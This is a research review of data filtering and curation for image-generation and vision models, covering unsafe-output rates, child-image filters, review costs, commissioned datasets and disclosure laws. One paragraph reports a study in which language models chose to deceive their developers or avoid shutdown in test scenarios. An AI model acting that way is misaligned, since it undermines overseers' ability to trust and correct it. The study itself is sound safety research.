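| Hate | 3.2% | 0.57% | 0.45% | 1.21% |
| Self-harm | 0.2% | 0.23% | 0.18% | 0.60% |

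Compared with the original data, removing the flagged images cut nudity by 40% and sexual content by a quarter, but violence by only 9%. It didn't reduce hate or self-harm at all. A developer can't predict these differences from how common each category is in the data. Weapons and drugs make up the largest share of the unsafe images, but removing them had less than half the effect of removing nudity.

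Friedrich and colleagues think this is because nudity depends on what a picture shows, while hate depends on context. A model has to learn from examples what a naked body looks like. But a picture of a crowd jeering at someone can be hateful even if the model learned crowds, angry faces and frightened faces from harmless pictures.

The explanation is plausible for hate, but there are too few different images of self-harm to test it for that category. The original data has only about 190, so removing them could hardly have had a large effect. To reach 9.6% contamination, the researchers added equal numbers of copies from every category, which raised the number of self-harm images to about 81,000, nearly all of them repeats. The share of output pictures showing self-harm roughly tripled, but only from 18 in 10,000 to 60. A dataset with 81,000 different pictures of self-harm might have had a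 larger effect.

### Unsafe output without unsafe training images

At 0% contamination, more than half of the unsafe output remains. LlavaGuard may have missed some unsafe images, so the researchers made a stricter dataset that kept only images all four classifiers labeled safe. This removed another 14.7% of the images, and the unsafe rate fell from 16.6% to 13.6%.

They argue that missed images can't explain the unsafe rate that remains after filtering, because only 1.0% of the images LlavaGuard had passed were flagged by most of the other classifiers. But in their own results, about 1% contamination is enough to raise the unsafe rate by several points, so missed images may explain the 3 points that the stricter filter removed. Missed images are less likely to explain the remaining 13.6%, unless all four classifiers overlook the same kinds of picture.

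Training on filtered web images can also lead to a lot of unsafe output. A model trained on 1.49 million real web images that LlavaGuard classified as safe had an unsafe rate of 23.1%, higher than the 20.6% for the unfiltered synthetic data. The experiment didn't include a matching model trained on real images with the unsafe ones left in, so it doesn't show how much filtering helps with web data.

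The text encoder made a larger difference than filtering. The main experiment used T5-Gemma, which stayed fixed while the generator trained. The researchers repeated the training with CLIP's encoder and with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP that other researchers had retrained to weaken its representation of unsafe concepts.

| Text encoder | Unsafe rate at 0% contamination | Unsafe rate at 1.2% contamination |
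|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

With SafeCLIP, even the model trained on unfiltered data was safer than the T5-Gemma model trained on filtered data. Filtering still lowered the unsafe rate by 3 to 4 points with every encoder, so combining the two measures works better than using either alone. Friedrich and colleagues report that SafeCLIP lowers the unsafe rate at 0% by 42%, but that figure is relative to T5-Gemma, which has a different design. Relative to ordinary CLIP, the safety training lowered the rate by about 35%. It caused no clear loss of quality, although pictures from both CLIP encoders scored lower on predicted human preference than those from T5-Gemma.

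The researchers attribute most of the remaining unsafe pictures to recombination, in which a model combines concepts it learned separately. For example, a model that has learned nurses' uniforms, wounds from medical drawings, and red liquid from pictures of paint may be able to draw a nurse covered in blood. The researchers reached this explanation by ruling out others and didn't test it directly. A direct test would be to remove one of the harmless concepts from the training data and measure whether unsafe pictures became rarer.

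The unsafe rate also depends on how many pictures a person generates from each prompt. The researchers had the model trained at 0% generate 16 pictures for each of 256 prompts. About 16% of the pictures were unsafe, but more than 40% of the prompts led to at least one unsafe picture. Only 2% of the prompts led to an unsafe picture all 16 times. A low rate per picture therefore gives less protection against someone who keeps trying.

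Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) recount an earlier example in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 used LAION's safety scores to leave out the images most likely to be sexual, but other researchers later found that the model could still generate sexually explicit pictures. The case doesn't show how much the filtering helped, because Stable Diffusion 2 also had a different text encoder from the first version. The filter also left in pictures with lower scores, so recombination isn't the only possible explanation for what the model could still generate.

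### How harmless fine-tuning reduces the benefit

Developers usually fine-tune a text-to-image model before releasing it, often on a small set of attractive pictures. Friedrich and colleagues did this with Alchemist, a public set of 3,350 images. The unsafe rate rose for every model, even though none of the four classifiers had flagged any of the images in the set.

| Contamination rate before fine-tuning | Unsafe rate before | Unsafe rate after |
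|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% |

The researchers write that fine-tuning reduced the advantage of filtering but did not erase it, because the gap between the models at 0% and 9.6% narrowed from 9.8 points to 6.9. Filtering loses a much larger share of its advantage for a developer who starts with the original data, because the gap between 0% and 1.2% narrowed from 4.0 points to 1.3, which is small enough to be chance.

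SafeCLIP's advantage held up better. In a shorter round of fine-tuning, the unsafe rate rose from 9.2% to 18.6% for the SafeCLIP model trained at 0% and from 15.8% to 24.5% for the T5-Gemma model, so SafeCLIP's lead shrank only from 6.6 percentage points to 5.9.

Fine-tuning on safe pictures can't have directly taught the models any new unsafe content. Friedrich and colleagues suggest it made the models better at drawing realistic pictures of all kinds, including the unsafe ones the prompts called for. They tested 17 downloadable image generators released between 2022 and early 2026 and found that newer ones tended to have higher unsafe rates, which fits this explanation. But those generators also differ in their training data and safeguards, so the trend could have other causes.

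This means developers who filter data before training need to measure safety again after every later stage. The experiment also didn't include safety fine-tuning, so it can't show whether filtering would still make a model safer after its developer had trained it to avoid unsafe pictures.

### Removing pictures of children

Recombination matters most for child sexual abuse material, because it means removing known abuse images from the data isn't enough. Thorn and other organisations therefore recommend that developers remove pictures of children from any dataset that contains adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow the organisations' recommendations.

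Creţu and colleagues tested whether this works. They compared more than 20 automated methods for finding children in image-text pairs, using the picture, the caption or both. The best method found 94% of the children in a labelled sample but wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without a child. They used this method to filter two datasets, of 2.3 million and 34 million images, and trained models with Stable Diffusion's design on the filtered and unfiltered versions. The filter was less accurate on the larger dataset and left an estimated 519,000 pictures of children in it.

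Creţu and colleagues couldn't legally or ethically test whether the models would generate abuse images, so they used a harmless combination, a child wearing glasses, and asked people to rate the pictures. Filtering made these pictures harder to obtain, and the children in them looked at least six years older. But it gave only limited protection for closed models, which people can use only through a company's service, because a determined user needed just a few more attempts. For open models, whose parameters anyone can download and change, they conclude that filtering gives no protection. They expect this to remain true even if a filter detects every child in the training images, because other people can later train the model on images like those the filter removed.

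A child wearing glasses is an imperfect substitute. Pictures of people with glasses are common and varied, and adding glasses to a face may be easier for a model than making other combinations. The study could therefore underestimate how much filtering protects. But commercial models train on far more images, so a filter with the same accuracy would leave many more images of children in their data. The protection was already weaker with the larger of the two datasets.

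Filtering also affected harmless subjects that often appear with children. With the larger dataset, which contains only pictures with faces, the filtered model was worse at drawing playgrounds. The filtered model trained on the smaller dataset, which has many pictures without people, still drew them well. With both datasets, filtering made the women in pictures of mothers look older. With the larger dataset, pictures of women and mothers also looked more like paintings than photographs. A filter with fewer false alarms fixed some of these problems but caused others.

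A general measure of picture quality mostly missed these changes. Creţu and colleagues compared the models on four sets of captions and found a statistically significant difference in only two of the comparisons. This weakens the claim in *No Safe Dose* that filtering does not reduce quality, since that study also relied on averages over ordinary captions. Such averages can also miss the side effect of DALL-E 2's filter, which led to fewer pictures of women.

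Developers could remove sexual content instead of images of children, or remove both. Creţu and colleagues chose children because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit", although their raters still disagreed about some pictures. A more drastic option is to remove all images of people. Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier model whose developers did this and then couldn't get it to generate people from either harmful or harmless prompts. This filter leaves the model with far fewer concepts to combine, but few developers would want a general image generator that can't generate people.

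### Comparison with text-only models

Filtering has worked better for factual knowledge in language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the remaining text. Their strictest filter removed between 8% and 10% of the documents. On one version of a test of related but harmless knowledge, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general abilities didn't suffer measurably. Fine-tuning on harmless data didn't restore the knowledge, and the models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the subject itself. The models could still use the information if it was in the prompt.

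By contrast, a study of offensive language found that including toxic text in training can make a model's toxicity easier to suppress later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a one-billion-parameter language model on clean web text plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, which made up 0% to 25% of the training data. With 10% 4chan posts, the model's toxicity score rose from 41 to 50 out of 100. But when the researchers adjusted the model's internal signals to suppress toxic language, its score fell to 16, while the model trained only on clean text scored 36 after the same adjustment. They think that a model with more toxic examples forms a clearer concept of toxicity, which is then easier to suppress. With ordinary fine-tuning on chosen examples instead, the advantage was slight (38 compared with 39).

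In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied what language models learn from text about AI. They asked models to choose between two actions in situations where an AI could, for example, deceive its developers or avoid being shut down. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%, while adding invented stories and articles about well-behaved AI reduced it to 9%. The benefit of the added text persisted after safety training. The researchers wrote the added text to match situations in the test, but it also helped in situations for which they had written no examples. There, the model chose the harmful action 40% of the time with ordinary text, 22% with most discussion of AI removed and 6% with the added text.

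O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies. A fact about a virus appears in few documents, and a model that has never read it can't easily work it out from other facts. Rudeness needs no special knowledge, so a model can produce it from ordinary words. Unsafe pictures seem more like rudeness, because a model can assemble many of them from common parts such as bodies, weapons and facial expressions. This would explain why harmless fine-tuning made the image models produce unsafe pictures more often but didn't restore the biology knowledge.

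Nobody has tested this explanation by applying comparable filters to both kinds of model. The experiments also measured different things, since answering a biology question requires one correct fact, while many pictures count as unsafe. Li and colleagues' result raises the question of whether a text-to-image model trained on some unsafe pictures would be easier to make safe afterwards, which the image experiments don't answer.

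Some visual concepts may behave more like facts. Creţu and colleagues tried to get the original Stable Diffusion to draw a cartoon creature that first appeared after the model was trained. The model had learned about cats, leaves and cartoons, but none of the researchers' descriptions produced the creature. Filtering may therefore be much better at keeping a model from drawing something with a specific appearance, such as a private person's face, than at preventing nudity or violence in general. However, the model could draw the creature after the researchers trained it further on pictures of it.

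## What curation costs and where it breaks down

Human review of each image is an alternative to automatic filters, all of which make mistakes. It works well for a few thousand images, but its cost grows in proportion to the size of the dataset.

### Human review

Looking at every pair in LAION-5B for one second would take one person more than 550 years without days off, or about 810 working years of 2,000 hours each. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, this would cost about $24 million. LAION estimated that collecting another billion pairs would cost $5,000, whereas looking at a billion pairs for one second each would cost about $4 million.

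A large company could pay $24 million to have each pair reviewed for one second, but that is barely enough time to notice nudity or blood, and too short to read a caption and judge whether it insults the person in the picture. If two reviewers each spent ten seconds on every pair, the work would take about 16,000 person-years and cost nearly $490 million. WebLI-100B has 17 times as many pairs, so even a one-second review would take almost 14,000 person-years.

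Checking a random sample takes far less work. One person can look at 10,000 pairs for ten seconds each in 28 hours, and if about 3% are unsafe, the sample gives the rate to within a third of a percentage point. Sampling doesn't remove the unsafe pairs, though, and it can only measure how often common kinds of content appear. If one picture in a million is illegal, a sample of 10,000 has a 1% chance of containing one.

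### Automatic filters for rare material

Software can check every image, but rare targets cause a different problem. Suppose one image in a million in LAION-5B is a target, such as an abuse image, for a total of 5,850. Suppose also that a filter flags 99% of the targets (its recall) and 0.1% of the harmless images (its false-positive rate). These rates are invented, and they are better than those of many real detectors.

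| | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | about 5,792 | about 58 |
| Harmless images | 5.85 million | 5.84 billion |

The share of removed images that really are targets is the filter's precision:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{r\,\pi}{r\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}$$

Here r is the recall, f is the false-positive rate and π is the share of targets in the dataset. With r at 0.99, f at 0.001 and π at one in a million, the precision is about 0.1%, meaning that about one in a thousand removed images is a target. Precision is this low because harmless images outnumber targets by about a million to one.

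Wrongly removing 5.85 million harmless images would shrink the dataset by just 0.1%, which would hardly affect accuracy. It could still do damage if most of those images showed one subject, such as children at the beach. LAION removed far more harmless pairs per suspect link when it made Re-LAION-5B, leaving out about 65 million pairs partly to hide the 2,236 suspect links among them.

False alarms create more work when someone has to act on each one. A person who spent ten seconds on each image would need about eight years to check the flagged images, compared with about 8,000 years for the whole dataset. If a company reports flagged images without checking them, child-protection organisations have to check them instead, which is a drawback of over-inclusive scanning like Amazon's.

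The 58 missed targets are harder to deal with. To miss fewer than one, the filter would need a recall above 99.98%. A developer can raise recall by lowering the filter's threshold, but this also flags more harmless images. If the false-positive rate rose to 1%, the filter would remove 58 million of them.

The odds are less extreme for common targets, but filters can still make many errors. The filter for children that found 94% of them in a labelled sample removed 27% of the Conceptual Captions images that Creţu and colleagues had downloaded. They estimated that only about 7% of the downloaded images showed a child, so roughly three in four of the removed images were false alarms.

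### The price of running a classifier

That filter uses a vision-language model to check whether the picture shows a child, and also searches the caption for 556 child-related terms. It takes 0.17 seconds per image on an A100, a data-centre GPU. Creţu and colleagues needed eight of these GPUs for nine days to label their 34.3 million images from LAION-Face, the part of LAION-400M with human faces.

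At the same speed, labelling LAION-5B would take about 295,000 GPU-hours. The largest training run in DataComp took about 41,000, so labelling the data this way could use several times as much computing as training a model on it. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, labelling would cost about $590,000.

The method that found the most children in LAION-Face was more expensive. It combined Amazon's Rekognition, which estimates ages from faces, with DeepSeek-V3, a language model that processed the caption and generated an explanation with its answer. Labelling each image-caption pair took 7.5 seconds. Creţu and colleagues estimated that labelling all of LAION-Face would cost $23,400 and take 11,920 days if the requests ran one after another. At the same price per image, labelling LAION-5B would cost about $4 million.

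Running many requests at once would shorten the wait, but DeepSeek limits how fast customers can send them. The researchers therefore chose the cheaper method, which found 87% of the children in their LAION-Face sample, compared with 92% for the other method. Across 34 million images, that means missing roughly 200,000 more pictures of children.

Even the more expensive method would cost far less than careful human review. For a large company, the main obstacle to automatic filtering is the error rate rather than the cost. University researchers are more likely to have to choose an error rate based on what they can afford.

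### Commissioned photographs

A developer can pay people to take new photographs instead of filtering bad pictures out of a web pool. *GeoDE* (Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of 61,940 photographs of 40 kinds of object, such as stoves, front doors and dustbins, from six regions of the world. More than 4,500 paid workers took the pictures with a phone app. They were asked to take new photographs, each with one clearly visible object and, if possible, no people. Staff at the data company Appen checked every picture, and only 0.78% contained identifying information.

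Each image cost $1.08, not counting the researchers' time, so the whole set cost about $67,000. Workers sent too few photos of stoves until the researchers clarified the instructions, redefining a stove as any cooking surface.

Commissioning also changes what the pictures look like. People tend to post attractive or unusual things online, and the stoves in GeoDE look more used than those in ImageNet. On GeoDE, OpenAI's CLIP recognised 85.8% of the objects from Europe and 78.7% of those from Africa. For stoves, the rate was 95% in the Americas and 67% in East Asia.

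Adding GeoDE's images to ImageNet's for training improved accuracy by 9.0% on Dollar Street and by 20.9% on GeoDE's own test images. The larger gain on GeoDE suggests that part of the benefit comes from similarity between the training and test images. In another trial, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested classifiers on Dollar Street and needed 3,000 GeoDE training images to match 250 from Dollar Street. When they tested on GeoDE, all 4,788 Dollar Street images of the same objects couldn't match 250 from GeoDE. They conclude that a GeoDE image is worth more, but both results also show how poorly one carefully made dataset can substitute for another.

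### Consenting people

Photographs of people cost much more. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes FHIBE, a dataset Sony AI built to test vision models for bias. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The people photographed agreed to the use of their pictures, reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, and can withdraw at any time and keep their pay. Their median pay was 12 times the local minimum wage.

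Sony collected 28,703 images for about $308,500, or $10.75 each, and published 36% of them. It left out images if it couldn't validate consent or if they prominently showed logos or other protected material. Quality checks, legal work and a data platform added about $450,000. The total was about $74 per published image, not counting the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project at some point over two to three years.

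Part of the money went toward protecting people's privacy. The team used an image generator to paint over bystanders, number plates and credit cards, then checked each picture by hand. It didn't rely on blurring faces, since a tattoo or birthmark can still identify someone.

Consent also affected who could take part. According to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), Sony excluded residents of California, Illinois, Texas, Washington and mainland China, and required participants to pass a short English test. Sony wanted roughly equal numbers across 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry, but ended up with too few older people and people with lighter skin. About 45% of the images come from Africa and 4% from Europe. Paying people for their pictures gives a developer more control over who is pictured than a web crawl does, but the result still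 depends on who accepts the offer.

Xiang and colleagues also found less visual variety in FHIBE than in web datasets. People in FHIBE tend to be close to the camera and near the centre of the picture, which probably explains why many models did better on it than on web-based tests. A developer who tests a model only on such pictures may underestimate how often it fails on ordinary ones.

### Spoken captions

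For *Molmo and PixMo*, Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024), mainly at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, commissioned captions rather than pictures. They wanted detailed descriptions that no other vision-language model had written. People who type descriptions tend to mention only a few obvious things, and some paste in text from a chatbot. The team therefore asked people to talk about each picture for at least 60 seconds, later 90, while answering seven set questions. Software transcribed the recordings, and a language model that could not see the picture tidied or merged the transcripts.

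This produced 1.3 million descriptions of 712,000 images. The final captions average 196 words, compared with 11 in COCO. The recordings are also evidence that a person described the images. At the minimum length, they total about 21,700 hours of speech, or 11 person-years, excluding time spent looking at the images or checking the work. Recording one 90-second description for each pair in LAION-5B would take about 73,000 person-years.

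Other teams have adopted the method. *DenseAnnotate* (2025) sets a one-minute minimum and, to limit tiredness, a three-minute cut-off, and asks people to label at least five objects in their native language. *Molmo2* (2026) extends spoken captions to 104,000 videos, but its captions are not purely human because an existing model adds details that the speakers left out.

PixMo solves the problem of poor captions but not the others. Its pictures come from the web, so the people in them never agreed to take part. The models trained on it also start from an image encoder, usually OpenAI's CLIP, pretrained on web data.

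### Enough for testing, too few for training

| Dataset | What people supplied | Size | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoDE | Photographs of objects | 61,940 images | $1.08 per image |
| FHIBE | Photographs and details of themselves | 10,318 images | $10.75 per image collected, plus about $450,000 |
| PixMo captions | Spoken descriptions of web images | 712,000 images | At least 21,700 hours of speech |

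Testing a model takes far fewer images than training one. With 1,000 images per group, a researcher can measure a model's accuracy on each group to within about three percentage points. FHIBE is large enough for this if the groups are broad. But grouping by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone together produces 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each. In a group of nine, one mistake changes the measured accuracy by 11 percentage points.

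OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs. Collecting that many images would cost about $430 million at GeoDE's price per image and $4.3 billion at FHIBE's price per collected image. At the same two prices, LAION-5B's 5.85 billion images would cost $6.3 billion and $63 billion respectively. These sums assume that the price per image stays the same as the dataset grows, which is doubtful. GeoDE's workers supplied about 14 images each, and at that rate 400 million images would require nearly 30 million workers.

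A developer may need fewer than 400 million commissioned pictures, since a model could learn more from a varied, well-captioned one than from an average web image. How many fewer is unknown, because no one has trained a general contrastive or text-to-image model on commissioned pictures alone at anything like this scale. FHIBE's terms forbid training, except for methods that detect or reduce bias.

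Small collections can still influence large ones. Fang and colleagues' filter, for example, relied on checked captions. A developer could also use a commissioned set to find out which groups' pictures a filter discards. This improves the selection, but the selected pictures still come from the web and were collected without consent.

### Openly licensed and public-domain images

Images with open licences cost much less than commissioned ones because they already exist. *CommonCanvas* (Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) assembled about 70 million pictures with Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work under stated conditions. Most had no useful caption, so the team captioned them with BLIP-2, a model that describes pictures. Human raters judged the largest CommonCanvas text-to-image model about as good as Stable Diffusion 2, although the dataset was about 3% the size of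 LAION-2B.

This is good evidence that a developer can train a text-to-image model of 2022 quality without billions of web pictures. It offers little evidence about bias or safety, and the captions introduce a new risk. When Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to test BLIP-2, the model sometimes answered neutral questions about a person's job with words such as "prostitute", "drug dealer" and "thief", and these answers varied with the person's pronouns and ancestry. It also got women's pronouns wrong about five times as often as men's. A model trained on BLIP-2's captions could learn such errors even when the pictures are harmless.

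*Public Domain 12M* (PD12M; Meyer, Padgett and colleagues, 2024) has 12.4 million images that are in the public domain or whose owners have given up their rights, again with synthetic captions. It is about as large as Conceptual 12M and a sixth the size of CommonCanvas's collection. Many works enter the public domain because they are old, so such a collection can easily contain more pictures of women and men in outdated work roles than a recent web crawl. A developer would have to balance it like any other dataset.

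Both collections reduce the risk of copyright claims, but Prabhu and Birhane's objection still applies because a licence doesn't show that the people pictured consented.

### Synthetic images and what they inherit

A developer can avoid photographs altogether by training on generated pictures. Brusini, Sbrolli and colleagues (2026), in *PolyGen*, trained contrastive models from scratch in this way:

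1. A language model wrote short captions, each about a concept from MetaCLIP's list.
2. Up to four image generators drew each caption: Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL-Turbo and SANA.
3. The contrastive model learned to place all the pictures of a caption near that caption.

Every model trained on 500,000 pictures, so more pictures per caption meant fewer captions. The table shows the combined improvement over a model trained on one Stable Diffusion 1.5 picture per caption, and how often the right ImageNet label was among each model's top five predictions.

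| Pictures per caption | Generators | Combined improvement | ImageNet, top five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 8.2% |
| 1 | 4 | 6.2% | 8.9% |
| 4 | 1 | 14.1% | 9.6% |
| 4 | 4 | 19.0% | 9.9% |

Brusini and colleagues emphasise the variety of generators, but most of the improvement came from showing the model several pictures of each caption. The 19% improvement is also relative to a weak starting point. A model whose top five guesses miss the right label for nine pictures out of ten is far from useful, although half a million pictures is a tiny dataset to train on. The researchers acknowledge that models trained only on synthetic data still do worse than those trained on real data.

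They give two reasons for the gap. Older generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 draw varied pictures with visible flaws, and a model can learn the flaws instead of the subject. Newer ones follow the caption more closely but tend to draw the same few versions of a scene. If a generator draws nearly every kitchen in one style, a model trained on its pictures may fail on kitchens elsewhere, as models trained on English-only data did.

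Synthetic pictures also carry over what their generator learned from the web. If Stable Diffusion draws mostly women for "a nurse", a contrastive model trained on its pictures will learn the same association. Synthetic pictures can be unsafe too, and some of the images in Friedrich and colleagues' generated training data were flagged.

The method has an advantage for balancing because a developer who writes the captions can ask for equal numbers of male and female nurses without guessing anyone's gender from a photograph. PolyGen's tests covered classification, retrieval and attention to wording, so they don't show whether balanced captions would produce a less biased model.

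### Problems that more money does not solve

Reviewers disagree about what to remove. Creţu and colleagues' raters couldn't agree on whether 15 of 2,000 LAION-Face pictures showed children, even though "child" has a clear legal definition. The team left these pictures out when it measured its detectors, which probably makes the detectors look slightly better than they are. "Unsafe" has no comparable definition, so a horror fan and the parent of a small child could reasonably disagree about the zombie nurse photograph. Developers could hire more reviewers to estimate more precisely how many people object to it, but they would still have to decide whose objections count.

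Review can also harm reviewers. LAION's classifier tagged about 180 million pairs as unsafe, and looking at each for one second would take 25 person-years, much of it spent on pornography. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said that viewing disturbing posts had damaged their mental health. Hash lists spare reviewers from seeing known abuse images again, but a person or a fallible classifier still has to identify new material.

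The law makes detectors for abuse images hard to test. Measuring a recall of 99% to within one percentage point takes about 400 known abuse images, which most developers can't legally hold, so they have to rely on organisations such as C3P. Most developers therefore couldn't check the 99% in the calculation above for themselves.

In autumn 2024, Creţu and colleagues could download only 34.3 million of LAION-Face's 50 million images because the other links were dead. So an audit or a set of safety labels from 2022 describes a collection that a new user can no longer obtain. Keeping copies of the images would solve this, but it would also preserve images that people have since deleted from the web.

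Withdrawing a dataset doesn't remove the copies either. Xiang and colleagues compared FHIBE with 27 other datasets of people, seven of which had been revoked by their creators, usually without a reason given. They note that revoked datasets continue to circulate in altered forms. Even FHIBE, which gives people the right to withdraw, has this problem. Sony promises to replace the pictures of anyone who leaves, but it can't delete them from copies that others have already downloaded.

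### Disclosure duties

Some laws now require developers to describe their training data. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act makes providers of general-purpose AI models publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they trained on. This has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's template for the summary covers the main datasets, the web domains that supplied the most content, and a general description of how the provider removed illegal material.

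California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under it, developers of generative AI systems available to Californians must post a summary of their training data. The summary must cover the sources, the approximate number of examples, whether the data includes personal information, and whether the developer cleaned or modified it and why.

A reader would learn from the disclosures under both laws that a developer had filtered its data, but neither law requires the developer to publish the threshold, the share of harmful pictures that remained, or which groups lost the most pictures. A contrastive model that generates nothing on its own probably falls outside both laws, even if other companies use it to filter their data or to encode text for an image generator.
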